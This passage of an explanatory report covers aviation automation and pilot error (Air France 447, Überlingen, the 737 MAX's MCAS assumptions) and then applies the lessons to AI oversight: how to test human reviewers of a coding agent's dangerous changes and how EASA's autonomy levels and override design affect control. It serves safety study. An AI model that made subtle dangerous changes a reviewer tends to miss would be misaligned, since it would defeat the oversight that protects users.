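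Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* describes the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. By then the FAA had issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand, and it was introducing new training requirements. It is hard to tell how much these measures changed, because in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. The 2013 findings are therefore best treated as evidence about that period, and simulator studies like Casner's cannot show how common the same problems are today.

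### A sudden handover

An unexpected event can cause *startle*. The body reacts before the person understands what happened, attention narrows, and for a short time the person finds it harder to reason or remember a procedure. Pilots are most at risk of startle when automation that has worked for hours stops without warning.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France 447 over the Atlantic, eight minutes after the captain had left the cockpit. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The two copilots only had to hold the aircraft steady while the airspeed readings recovered. Instead, the one flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain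 returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but nobody diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal. Lack of practice made the problem worse, as the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. They did not recover even though a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. The remaining automation may also have misled them. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the pilot may have been following display guidance to raise the nose.

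Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar failure by blocking every airspeed sensor in the simulator. Fifteen of the 16 slowed down enough to trigger the stall warning. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which is the right response, but only five added power, and half of them set off the warning at least four times. They did better than the Air France crew, though they knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to go wrong.

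### Conflicting instructions

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller handling both aircraft was working alone at two screens and noticed the conflict late. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

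TCAS protects two aircraft by sending them in opposite directions. If one crew does the reverse of what TCAS instructs while the other complies, a collision becomes more likely. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions and repeated the order to descend. The Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between the conflicting TCAS instruction and the order of a controller who appeared to see all the traffic, and their manuals did not clearly say which took priority. ICAO later made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

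Bainbridge argued that a computer should not give instructions to a person who merely carries them out, since a machine could do that more reliably. By this reasoning, once pilots must always obey TCAS, the autopilot might as well fly the manoeuvre, as it can on some newer Airbus aircraft. The argument is weaker if pilots sometimes have good reason to disobey.

### Crew resource management

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes, but this works only if the second pilot speaks up and the first listens. In 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough. NASA held a workshop on such accidents the next year, and in 1981 United began one of the first programmes in *crew resource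 management* (CRM). CRM teaches crews to state their intentions, divide the work so that someone is always flying, question each other, and accept being questioned.

Researchers have good evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training changes what crews do, but much less evidence that it prevents accidents. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of CRM training. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish an effect on safety. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a smaller one on knowledge. Accidents are too rare for a comparison of a few trained and untrained crews to show an effect, and once nearly every airline had adopted CRM, no untrained group was left.

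Skitka tested whether a second person was enough without such training. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the copilot also doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help either. Students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer false instructions, an average of 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after normal training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to report.

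The participants were students, not airline crews, but Asiana 214 suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. An instructor and a third pilot were watching, and neither noticed the autothrottle mode. The NTSB listed the crew's nonstandard communication and the instructor's inadequate supervision among the contributing factors. A second pilot is a weaker safeguard than a second computer channel with its own power supply, because two people who trained at the same airline may share a wrong belief about how the automation works.

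### What human error statistics leave out

The share of aviation accidents attributed to human error, often given as 70 or 80 per cent, depends on how investigators classify causes. Asiana 214 counts as human error under the NTSB's probable cause, but the documentation and design of the autothrottle also contributed. The BEA's account of Air France 447 begins with ice in the sensors. Designers and managers are human too, so a broad enough definition of human error would cover almost every accident. NASA researchers (2009) called it simplistic to name human error as the cause and warned against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome that the crew could not yet see.

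The percentage also does not measure how often people prevent accidents. Suppose that 10,000 of ten million flights run into trouble that the automation cannot handle, and crews deal with all but ten of these. Crews also cause two accidents on otherwise normal flights, and two more accidents happen that nobody could have prevented. Human error then accounts for 12 of 14 accidents, or 86 per cent. If a machine replaced the crews, never made a mistake on a normal flight and coped with 99 per cent of the difficult ones, it would crash on 100 of those, and the total would rise from 14 accidents to 102. The machine would have to handle 99.88 per cent of the difficult flights to match the crews.

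These numbers are invented, but the 2013 working group did find that pilots frequently deal with risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used the group's estimate that pilots manage a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. They applied it to 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and assumed that human error played a part in 80 per cent of the 388 accidents:

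(244,000,000 × 0.2) ÷ (388 × 0.8) ≈ 157,000

By this estimate, pilots successfully handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident to which human error contributed. The ratio includes successes that accident statistics leave out, but it does not show how many accidents pilots prevented, because most malfunctions are minor and many would have done no harm if ignored.

In the NASA paper *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, Prinzel, Krois and colleagues argue that the absence of accidents is not a sufficient measure of safety and that organisations should learn from all operations, including those that go well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats people's variability as an asset, arguing that the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would rarely work without it. Variability can also make things worse, as it did at Überlingen, where one crew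 followed TCAS and the other did not. Deciding whether a particular task needs a person would require data on how often crews recover from situations that the automation would not have, but accident reports do not record flights that landed safely.

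## Testing assumptions about what pilots will do

Manufacturers must predict how pilots will respond to a failure before any airline crew has faced it. This prediction, called a *pilot-response assumption*, helps determine how severe engineers consider the failure, and therefore how reliable the equipment must be. Boeing's prediction for the 737 MAX was wrong, and investigators have documented the mistake in unusual detail.

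### When a safety assessment may count on the crew

Section 25.1302 of the US rules for large airliners covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that a qualified crew, trained on the equipment, can safely do every task it is meant for, whether they use it alone or with other cockpit equipment. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. This error-management requirement does not cover errors of skill in manual flying or errors caused by recklessness, malice or threats.

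Manufacturers previously had little or no guidance on errors that design encourages, according to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The FAA bases its level of scrutiny on how new and complex a feature is and how closely it connects to other systems.

Section 25.1322 requires alerts to tell pilots what is wrong and what, if anything, to do about it. Pilots must be able to notice and understand each alert even when several occur together. In 2020, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) complained that regulators interpret this rule inconsistently and force manufacturers to make costly changes that do not improve safety.

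Under section 25.1309, the rule on failure conditions, a safety assessment may take *credit* for what pilots do, which can lower the severity of a failure. In its 2024 circular, the FAA asks the manufacturer to verify first that the aircraft provides an indication of the failure in every relevant situation, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time. Their response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks.

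The result is a yes or a no: an action that passes the checks counts as done. The credit can be worth a great deal. Suppose that a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly. To keep crashes to one in a billion hours, crews would have to succeed 999 times in 1,000:

10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.999) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 3,000 crews in a simulator without a single failure. A few test pilots cannot provide that evidence, so the credit rests mostly on expert judgement.

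### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the engines and housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called MCAS partly to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots normally adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

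According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It started moving the stabiliser when one sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold, and moved the stabiliser back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. If a faulty sensor kept giving high readings, this cycle could repeat until the pilots used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

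### Four assumptions and an incomplete test

Boeing's engineers considered the possibility that MCAS would activate for no good reason and move the stabiliser as far as its limits allowed. For normal flight, they graded this as major, meaning that it might significantly increase the crew's work but would not cause a crash. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, among others:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure.
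- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately re-trim, or change the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions, to relieve the force on the column.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The NTSB therefore suspected that other aircraft had the same weakness. It asked the FAA to have other manufacturers re-examine their assessments and to alert foreign regulators.

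Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the column. Boeing said it did not simulate a faulty sensor because it was studying the response to the movement, whatever the cause.

The cause mattered because the same sensor fed other systems. On a real flight, a false high reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. It also triggered alerts that the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots usually respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but these pilots needed to raise it. Neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment examined how the combined alerts would affect the crew's choice of procedure.

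Another assumption was not written down. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, points out that Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down trim and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which also described the problem as continuous movement. However, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds and stopped. It also stopped when the pilots used their trim switches, then waited five seconds before moving the stabiliser again. A crew could reasonably have thought the trim was working again.

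Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016. The NTSB reports that pilots then re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and that the grade did not change. But Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing failed to re-run its safety assessments after increasing how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Both may be right, since a simulator session is only one part of a safety assessment. Even if Boeing repeated the session carefully, it would have learned little about the combined alerts without simulating the faulty sensor.

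### What three crews did

Three crews are known to have faced the complete failure. One flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed, and the other two flew the accident flights.

| | Boeing's assumption | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other alerts | Not simulated | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a general caution alert |
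| First use of the trim switches | Immediate, to relieve the force | Countered the movement | Countered the movement | Countered part of the movement |
| Cutout switches | Set as part of the runaway procedure | Set after several activations, reversed, then set again | Crew kept re-trimming instead | Set after the second activation, later apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Flight continues safely | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

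MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes of Lion Air 610. The crew repeatedly countered the movement, but did not fully counter the last few activations. They did most of what the third assumption predicted, but re-trimming could not stop MCAS from activating again.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to re-trim about three seconds after the movement ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began, though the captain may have pulled on the column sooner. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which would have been possible only with the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds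 later.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew identified the right switches and still lost the aircraft. They would have passed a test that recorded only whether pilots recognised the failure. The previous Lion Air crew showed that pilots could survive it, but they were the only one of the three crews to do so, and they needed several activations to work out what was happening.

### How the grade allowed a single sensor

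The ban on catastrophic single failures applies only to conditions that engineers graded as catastrophic. Boeing graded false activation of MCAS as major, so the supporting systems had to meet only the requirements for that grade. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, which Rose quotes, attributes the reliance on one sensor to incorrect assumptions about the crew and an incomplete review of the alerts. On that basis, the report found that the design "met all certification requirements".

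Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours. A function that depends on that sensor alone would fail a tenth as often as the target for a major condition allows. The same design would have failed ten times too often if engineers had graded the condition as hazardous, and 1,000 times too often if they had graded it as catastrophic. The single-failure rule would also have excluded the design in the catastrophic case, however reliable the sensor was. If the function required two sensors to agree, and they failed independently, both would give false high readings in the same hour about once in 10¹² hours.

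The severity grade also affects how much analysis engineers do. Under the current circular, the FAA expects a detailed safety analysis for each hazardous or catastrophic condition, but will often accept a qualitative assessment for a major one. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore lower the grade, remove the need for a second sensor, and reduce the analysis that might have exposed the assumption.

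### A ten-second response in 2012

Boeing had early evidence against its assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a flight simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) dates the test to 2012 and reports that a Boeing employee wrote to a colleague that November that "the reaction time was long". CBS News reports that the result appeared in six internal documents over several years, but that Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines.

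The test involved one pilot and an early version of MCAS, years before Boeing extended the function, so it does not show that Boeing knew the final design was catastrophic. According to Aviation Week, Boeing eventually determined that pilots could respond within four seconds, which helped to justify the major grade. Boeing was not required to disclose the test result, but the committee called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", according to Business Jet Traveler, and argued for a disclosure requirement.

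The committee described four seconds as the response time that federal guidelines assume. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of international regulators, gave a more complicated account, which GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) summarises. Under FAA guidance, test pilots must wait before they start to recover from a malfunction, allowing at least one second to recognise it and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers appear to have used this instruction to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond.

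A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects no malfunction. The reviewers found no studies to support the response times in the FAA's guidance. They found FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

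One slow response is strong evidence against a claim that pilots are almost never slow, although it cannot show how often they are. If only one pilot in 1,000 took more than ten seconds, a company that ran ten tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a response that slow. The sensible next step would have been to test more pilots and include the alerts that a faulty sensor causes.

### Design, training, maintenance or the crew

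Investigators agree that false sensor readings triggered MCAS, but they disagree about how much weight to give the other factors. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Besides the design and the assumptions about pilots, these included a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated and missing entries in the maintenance log. After landing, the previous crew reported the airspeed and altitude alerts but did not log the continuous stick shaker or their use of the runaway procedure. The next crew therefore had little warning that the aircraft still had the fault.

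Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and described its effect as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to "unrecoverable", arguing that the crew could have regained control by managing the event properly with the procedures then available. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* took a different view of the emphasis on pilots, in a section headed "The Pilot Response Blame Game". It pointed out that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, so they could hardly have practised for its failure.

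The NTSB can believe both that a better crew response would have saved the Ethiopian aircraft and that Boeing should not have relied on one. The first is a judgment about a particular flight, while a safety assessment has to consider nearly every crew that might face the failure, including those who are tired, inexperienced or already dealing with another problem. Better training and maintenance would have made a crash less likely, but Boeing controlled the number of sensors MCAS used, not how airlines trained their pilots or maintained the aircraft.

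### What has changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to reassess each significant change they make to an existing airliner, using realistic pilot response times, and to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. The law also requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations.

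Another provision bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has accounted for realistic pilot response times, supported by tests, analysis or other technical methods. The ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review, and the law lets the agency decide which regulations are necessary.

The FAA's 2024 circular carries out part of the law. Besides the three checks, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to rely on pilots to make up for inadequate design. If a delay would have severe effects, the manufacturer may need to provide an alert and evaluate the response. If a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA wants a more cautious design or analysis, or evidence that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. For MCAS, this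 would have meant asking whether false activation was still a major condition if the pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of four. The test pilot had concluded in 2012 that a delay that long made it catastrophic.

The new text would probably have exposed the problem if someone had listed the other alerts. But specialists still make a yes-or-no judgement about whether pilots will recognise a failure.

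GAMA's 2023 report made 15 recommendations, eight mainly for the industry and seven for regulators. GAMA recommended that manufacturers develop common methods for recording and validating assumptions about crews, measuring realistic response times, and checking the assumptions against in-service experience. The international reviewers had wanted the FAA to develop such tools. GAMA replied that the industry should do it because the FAA approves a manufacturer's data, not its analytical techniques. Manufacturers have the engineering knowledge for this work, but they would be designing the tests of their own assumptions. The chairman of GAMA's working group also worked for Boeing when the report appeared, which is a reason for regulators to examine the methods closely, though not to reject them.

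### Looking for errors before pilots make them

One of those methods followed in December 2024. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) adapts the functional hazard assessment to mistakes by pilots. A team of human-factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers breaks the crew's work into tasks. For each task, they go through a list of possible errors, such as forgetting a step, using the wrong control, acting too late or misreading a display. They then grade the consequences twice, without and with the protections in the design:

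| Step | Example: selecting a new heading after take-off |
|---|---|
| Task | Turn a knob until the display shows the assigned heading |
| Error | The pilot selects the wrong heading |
| Result without protections | The aircraft may hit another: catastrophic |
| Protections | The other pilot checks the display; TCAS warns of traffic |
| Result with protections | The aircraft comes too close to another and the crew has much more to do: major |
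| Decision | Acceptable |

The grades in this example are illustrative. The team compares the two grades to see which protections need the most evidence. The second pilot and TCAS lower the grade from catastrophic to major, so the team should examine closely whether they would work.

Under GAMA's method, an error in normal conditions is acceptable if its result is no worse than "major". Otherwise the designers should add protection or change the design. After trying every practicable measure, they may still argue that the error is not "reasonably expected in service", for example because the controls have different shapes or the pilot would have to make two unusual movements. This argument depends on an informal judgement of probability, although the method does not calculate probabilities, and it applies to the errors with the worst results.

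Error analysis can find mistakes that tests miss. If one crew in 100 makes a particular error, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it won't occur in a test with ten crews. Testers could set up the error, but then the pilots might guess what was coming. Tests can reveal errors that nobody on the team thought of, so GAMA recommends using them to check the analysis when a design is new.

The method is less helpful for cases like MCAS, where pilots must respond to a failure. GAMA sets no acceptable grade for errors in that situation, because the failure itself may already be hazardous. It also recommends considering one error at a time, but the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced several alerts and had to make a series of decisions. A manufacturer could follow the method carefully and still need to simulate the whole failure realistically.

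### What researchers still cannot tell the FAA

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and found the qualitative methods unsatisfactory. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, still listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates as a research gap. It also listed practical measures of workload and the management of faults that develop over time.

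They warned that a response time measured in one situation applies poorly to others. This makes the law harder to carry out, because no single number can replace four seconds. A pilot may respond to an engine fire bell almost at once but take a minute to notice a slow navigation error. Manufacturers would have to measure the response to each important failure separately, or show that the design allows so much time that the exact figure does not matter.

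Cardosi and colleagues also suggested keeping a record of FAA decisions about pilot training and exploring ways to collect data on pilots' performance after approval. The ten FAA staff they interviewed described procedures that varied with the chairperson of each evaluation board. Evidence on how pilots respond to multiple alerts is also limited. For one project on the subject, listed in the FAA's *Flight Deck Maintenance System Integration HF Research Program*, researchers reviewed the literature, 20 incident records and five reports on accidents or serious incidents. These sources can suggest what can go wrong, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it happens.

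### When the safeguard is a human reviewer

AI developers make a similar assumption when they count on a programmer to review a coding agent's changes. Suppose that the agent makes a dangerous change in one task out of 10,000, and that the reviewer catches 99 per cent of dangerous changes. The developer calculates that one in a million will get through:

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per task

The developer can test the agent to measure how often it makes a dangerous change, but often has only an impression of how often the reviewer misses one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the reviewer misses no more than 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 dangerous changes with no misses. At the natural rate of one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read three million changes to see 300 dangerous ones. Testers could plant one in every 20 changes and need only 6,000 reviews, but reviewers who keep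 finding dangerous changes will probably stay more alert than those who almost never see one. Testers could vary the rate and measure whether reviewers miss a larger share as dangerous changes become rarer.

The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, with their usual workload and deadlines, and they should not know which changes are part of the test. The errors should come with whatever would accompany them in practice, such as a long list of harmless warnings or a confident explanation from the agent. If testers insert a crude mistake into otherwise clean code, they repeat the flaw in Boeing's simulator test, in which pilots saw the effect of the failure without the distractions that came with it.

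Testers also have to decide what counts as catching an error. A reviewer who feels uneasy but approves the change has not caught the error, and neither has one who rejects the change after the agent has already acted. As the Ethiopian crew's experience shows, even the right diagnosis may not be enough, so the test should continue until the system is safe again.

The reviewer's score also depends on which errors the agent makes. Suppose that 98 per cent of the agent's dangerous changes are obvious and 2 per cent are subtle, and that the reviewer catches all of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 99 per cent. If a new version of the agent stops making the obvious errors but makes just as many subtle ones, the catch rate falls to 50 per cent.

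| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes per million tasks | 100 | 2 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 99% | 50% |
| Dangerous changes that get through, per million tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Developer's estimate if it keeps the old 99% | 1 | 0.02 |

The new agent is 50 times better on its own, but just as many dangerous changes get through. A developer who did not retest the reviewer would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

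## Designing AI assistants and reduced crews

How much a safety argument relies on pilots depends on which decisions the designers leave to them. EASA classifies AI systems by who makes each decision and who carries it out. Its scale runs from Level 0, where a system only processes information in the background, to Level 3, where it decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

### One diversion at seven levels

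Suppose a thunderstorm closes an airliner's destination airport shortly before the plane arrives. Airport A is 25 minutes away, but the storm may reach it. Airport B has clear weather but is 40 minutes away in the opposite direction. The plane has fuel for 80 minutes, of which the crew must keep 30 in reserve. The table applies EASA's levels to this invented case.

| Level | EASA's term | What the system does | What people do |
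|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Information automation | Sorts weather reports for the airline's other software | Pilots compare the airports without dealing with the AI |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Shows where the storm will be in an hour | Pilots work out the options, choose one and fly there |
| 1B | Assistance with decisions | Recommends B and gives reasons | Pilots decide and enter the new route |
| 2A | Cooperation | Enters the route and turns towards B after the pilots choose it | Pilots direct the system, watch it and can stop it |
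| 2B | Collaboration | Proposes B, revises the plan with the pilots when a passenger falls ill, and starts some tasks itself | Pilots work on the plan with the system and can override it |
| 3A | Advanced automation with a human safeguard | Chooses B and flies there | Someone monitors remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | Chooses B and flies there | Nobody takes part |

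At Level 1, the system's recommendations take effect only when a pilot acts on them, so the aircraft stays on its route if the crew overlooks one. At Level 2, the system can act on its own and could change the route without the crew noticing, although the pilots still have full oversight, can override it at any time, and remain accountable for the flight. Level 3 gives the system full authority, and EASA acknowledges that it will have to reconsider who is accountable.

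Level 2 covers cooperation and collaboration, which differ in how the pilots and the system divide the work. In cooperation, the system helps the pilots reach their goal, follows a division of tasks that the designers set in advance, and reports what it has done. In collaboration, the pilots and the system share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can reassign tasks as they go.

A higher level does not necessarily mean more danger. A Level 1 system that recommends too short a runway could do more harm than a Level 2 system that only adjusts the cabin lighting. EASA therefore grades the severity of failures separately, using development assurance levels.

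### What a person needs to oversee a machine

In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the human to have a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and suggests asking whether that role is realistic when something goes wrong.

Time is the easiest of these needs to calculate. The crew in the example has 50 minutes of usable fuel and needs 40 to reach B, so it must turn within ten minutes, assuming B gets no further away. Suppose checking the weather, runway and fuel takes six minutes. If the system recommends B after two minutes, the crew has time to check. If the system takes seven, only three minutes remain, and the pilots must either accept the recommendation without a full check or lose the option of diverting to B.

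They also need the right information. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed account of how the model works internally, but a pilot needs something short enough to use in flight. For the diversion, this might be the expected fuel on landing at each airport, when the storm should reach A, and the age of the weather report.

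The explanation must also give the real reasons for a recommendation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a diversion assistant from the European research project HAIKU that considers passengers' connecting flights as well as runway length and fuel. If the assistant chose one airport over another because of connecting flights but the display mentioned only the weather, it could mislead a crew with a seriously ill passenger.

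Collaboration also requires that the crew be able to correct the system. The pilots may know about the ill passenger before that information reaches the system, while the system may have a newer weather report. In practice, "shared awareness" means that the system displays the assumptions behind its plan and the pilots can change them. Displaying these assumptions adds information to the screen, but the experienced controllers in Cartocci's study preferred a plainer display.

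Pilots' authority to overrule an AI assistant depends on the airline as well as the software. If an airline makes crews justify every rejected recommendation in writing, some will accept recommendations they doubt. Pilots also need practice making decisions themselves, because those who never choose a diversion airport will find it hard to judge the system's choice.

An override can become useless even though the button still works. Suppose that a Level 2 system has already turned towards B, and after *t* minutes the crew learns that B has closed. Returning to A takes *t* + 25 minutes, so the crew can reach it without using the reserve only if:

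t + (t + 25) ≤ 50, so t ≤ 12.5 minutes

After that point, the override would still turn the aircraft around, but too late to reach A with the reserve intact. A good display would count down to that point.

Designers can also weaken an override by treating a lack of response as approval. In another HAIKU case, an assistant in a remote control tower may take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. This saves work, but a controller who is busy with another aircraft approves the action by default.

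Some developers are limiting their systems to advising the crew. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. According to Ryan, the company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the system's reasoning. This description fits Level 1B. In September 2026, EASA chose FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its AI conference. Attendees voted on the medals, so a prize would be weak evidence of safety.

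### A teammate or a tool

EASA's 2024 guidance calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA objects to the word "teaming" and wants people to treat AI as a tool, not as a person.

The FAA's concern matters in practice because pilots who treat an AI system's agreement as a copilot's second opinion may count the same evidence twice. A copilot holds a licence, can be held responsible, and may have noticed something the captain missed. But an AI system that recommended an option because of a faulty weather report will probably also confirm that the option is a good choice.

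People who favour "teaming" want designers to plan for information to flow both ways, which the word "tool" does not suggest. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the important boundary between 2A and 2B. Up to 2A, AI may be "just more automation", but a 2B system can start tasks and negotiate with the crew. The paper also warns that people using a language model may feel they are dealing with a person, although the model has no understanding or mind. Its position on this point is close to the FAA's.

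Much of the dispute is therefore about wording, especially since EASA keeps the human accountable throughout Level 2. The practical disagreement is about whether a system should be able to change the division of work during a flight. If the system takes over a radio call that the pilot is preparing to make, both may call, or each may leave the call to the other. Designers can avoid this by fixing in advance who does what, but then the system cannot take over a task when the pilot is overloaded.

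The FAA's four categories of automation do not correspond exactly to EASA's levels either. Automation that needs no supervision in cruise but leaves storms to the pilot is "alternative" under the FAA's scheme. Under EASA's, it falls between Level 2, which requires full oversight, and Level 3.

### How HAIKU reviews a design

HAIKU turned the general principles into 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness to use the system. The project applied them to three early prototypes: the diversion assistant, a cockpit assistant that directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, and a control-tower assistant. Licensed pilots and controllers tried the prototypes in simulations. In the diversion case, the crew stayed in charge but could negotiate with the assistant.

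Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe a review that uses an earlier set of 160 questions. A human-factors specialist leads a team that includes the design's owner, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried the system. For each requirement, the team decides whether the design meets it, needs to change, or cannot yet be judged. Each analysis typically takes one to five days.

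One example is a tool that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Users found some of its explanations unclear, and some missed the arrows that showed a change in the order. The team still answered "yes" when asked whether the tool made it clear that a problem was resolved, and noted only that the arrows might need to be more visible, so a simple count of requirements met would not have revealed this problem.

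The team found other problems by working through scenarios step by step:

- If the connection to the display failed, the controller could keep seeing an old order.
- When a flight school started flying unannounced, the tool did not add its aircraft to the sequence.
- A controller taking over from a colleague might arrive in the middle of a change, so the handover needed a short briefing on the tool.

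Kirwan and colleagues report that a similar review of a cockpit system also led to design changes that the system's developers and users welcomed. This is good evidence that the reviews find problems early, when they are cheaper to fix. Nobody compared the results with failures in service, however, so the evidence doesn't show that the reviews find most of the problems.

HAIKU's requirements may also need to expand to cover large language models. The project excluded them because it understood the EU AI Act to rule them out for safety-critical systems. EASA's proposed Issue 3 includes them, with strict limits on how critical their use can be, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises Issue 3's opening chapters.

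### When the human is remote or absent

Issue 3 of EASA's guidance, which is still a proposal, would extend the guidance to Level 3. The blog post describes two substitutes for a pilot who watches continuously. With *remote oversight*, a person elsewhere intervenes when the system raises an alert. With *delegated oversight*, a separate system watches in place of a human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

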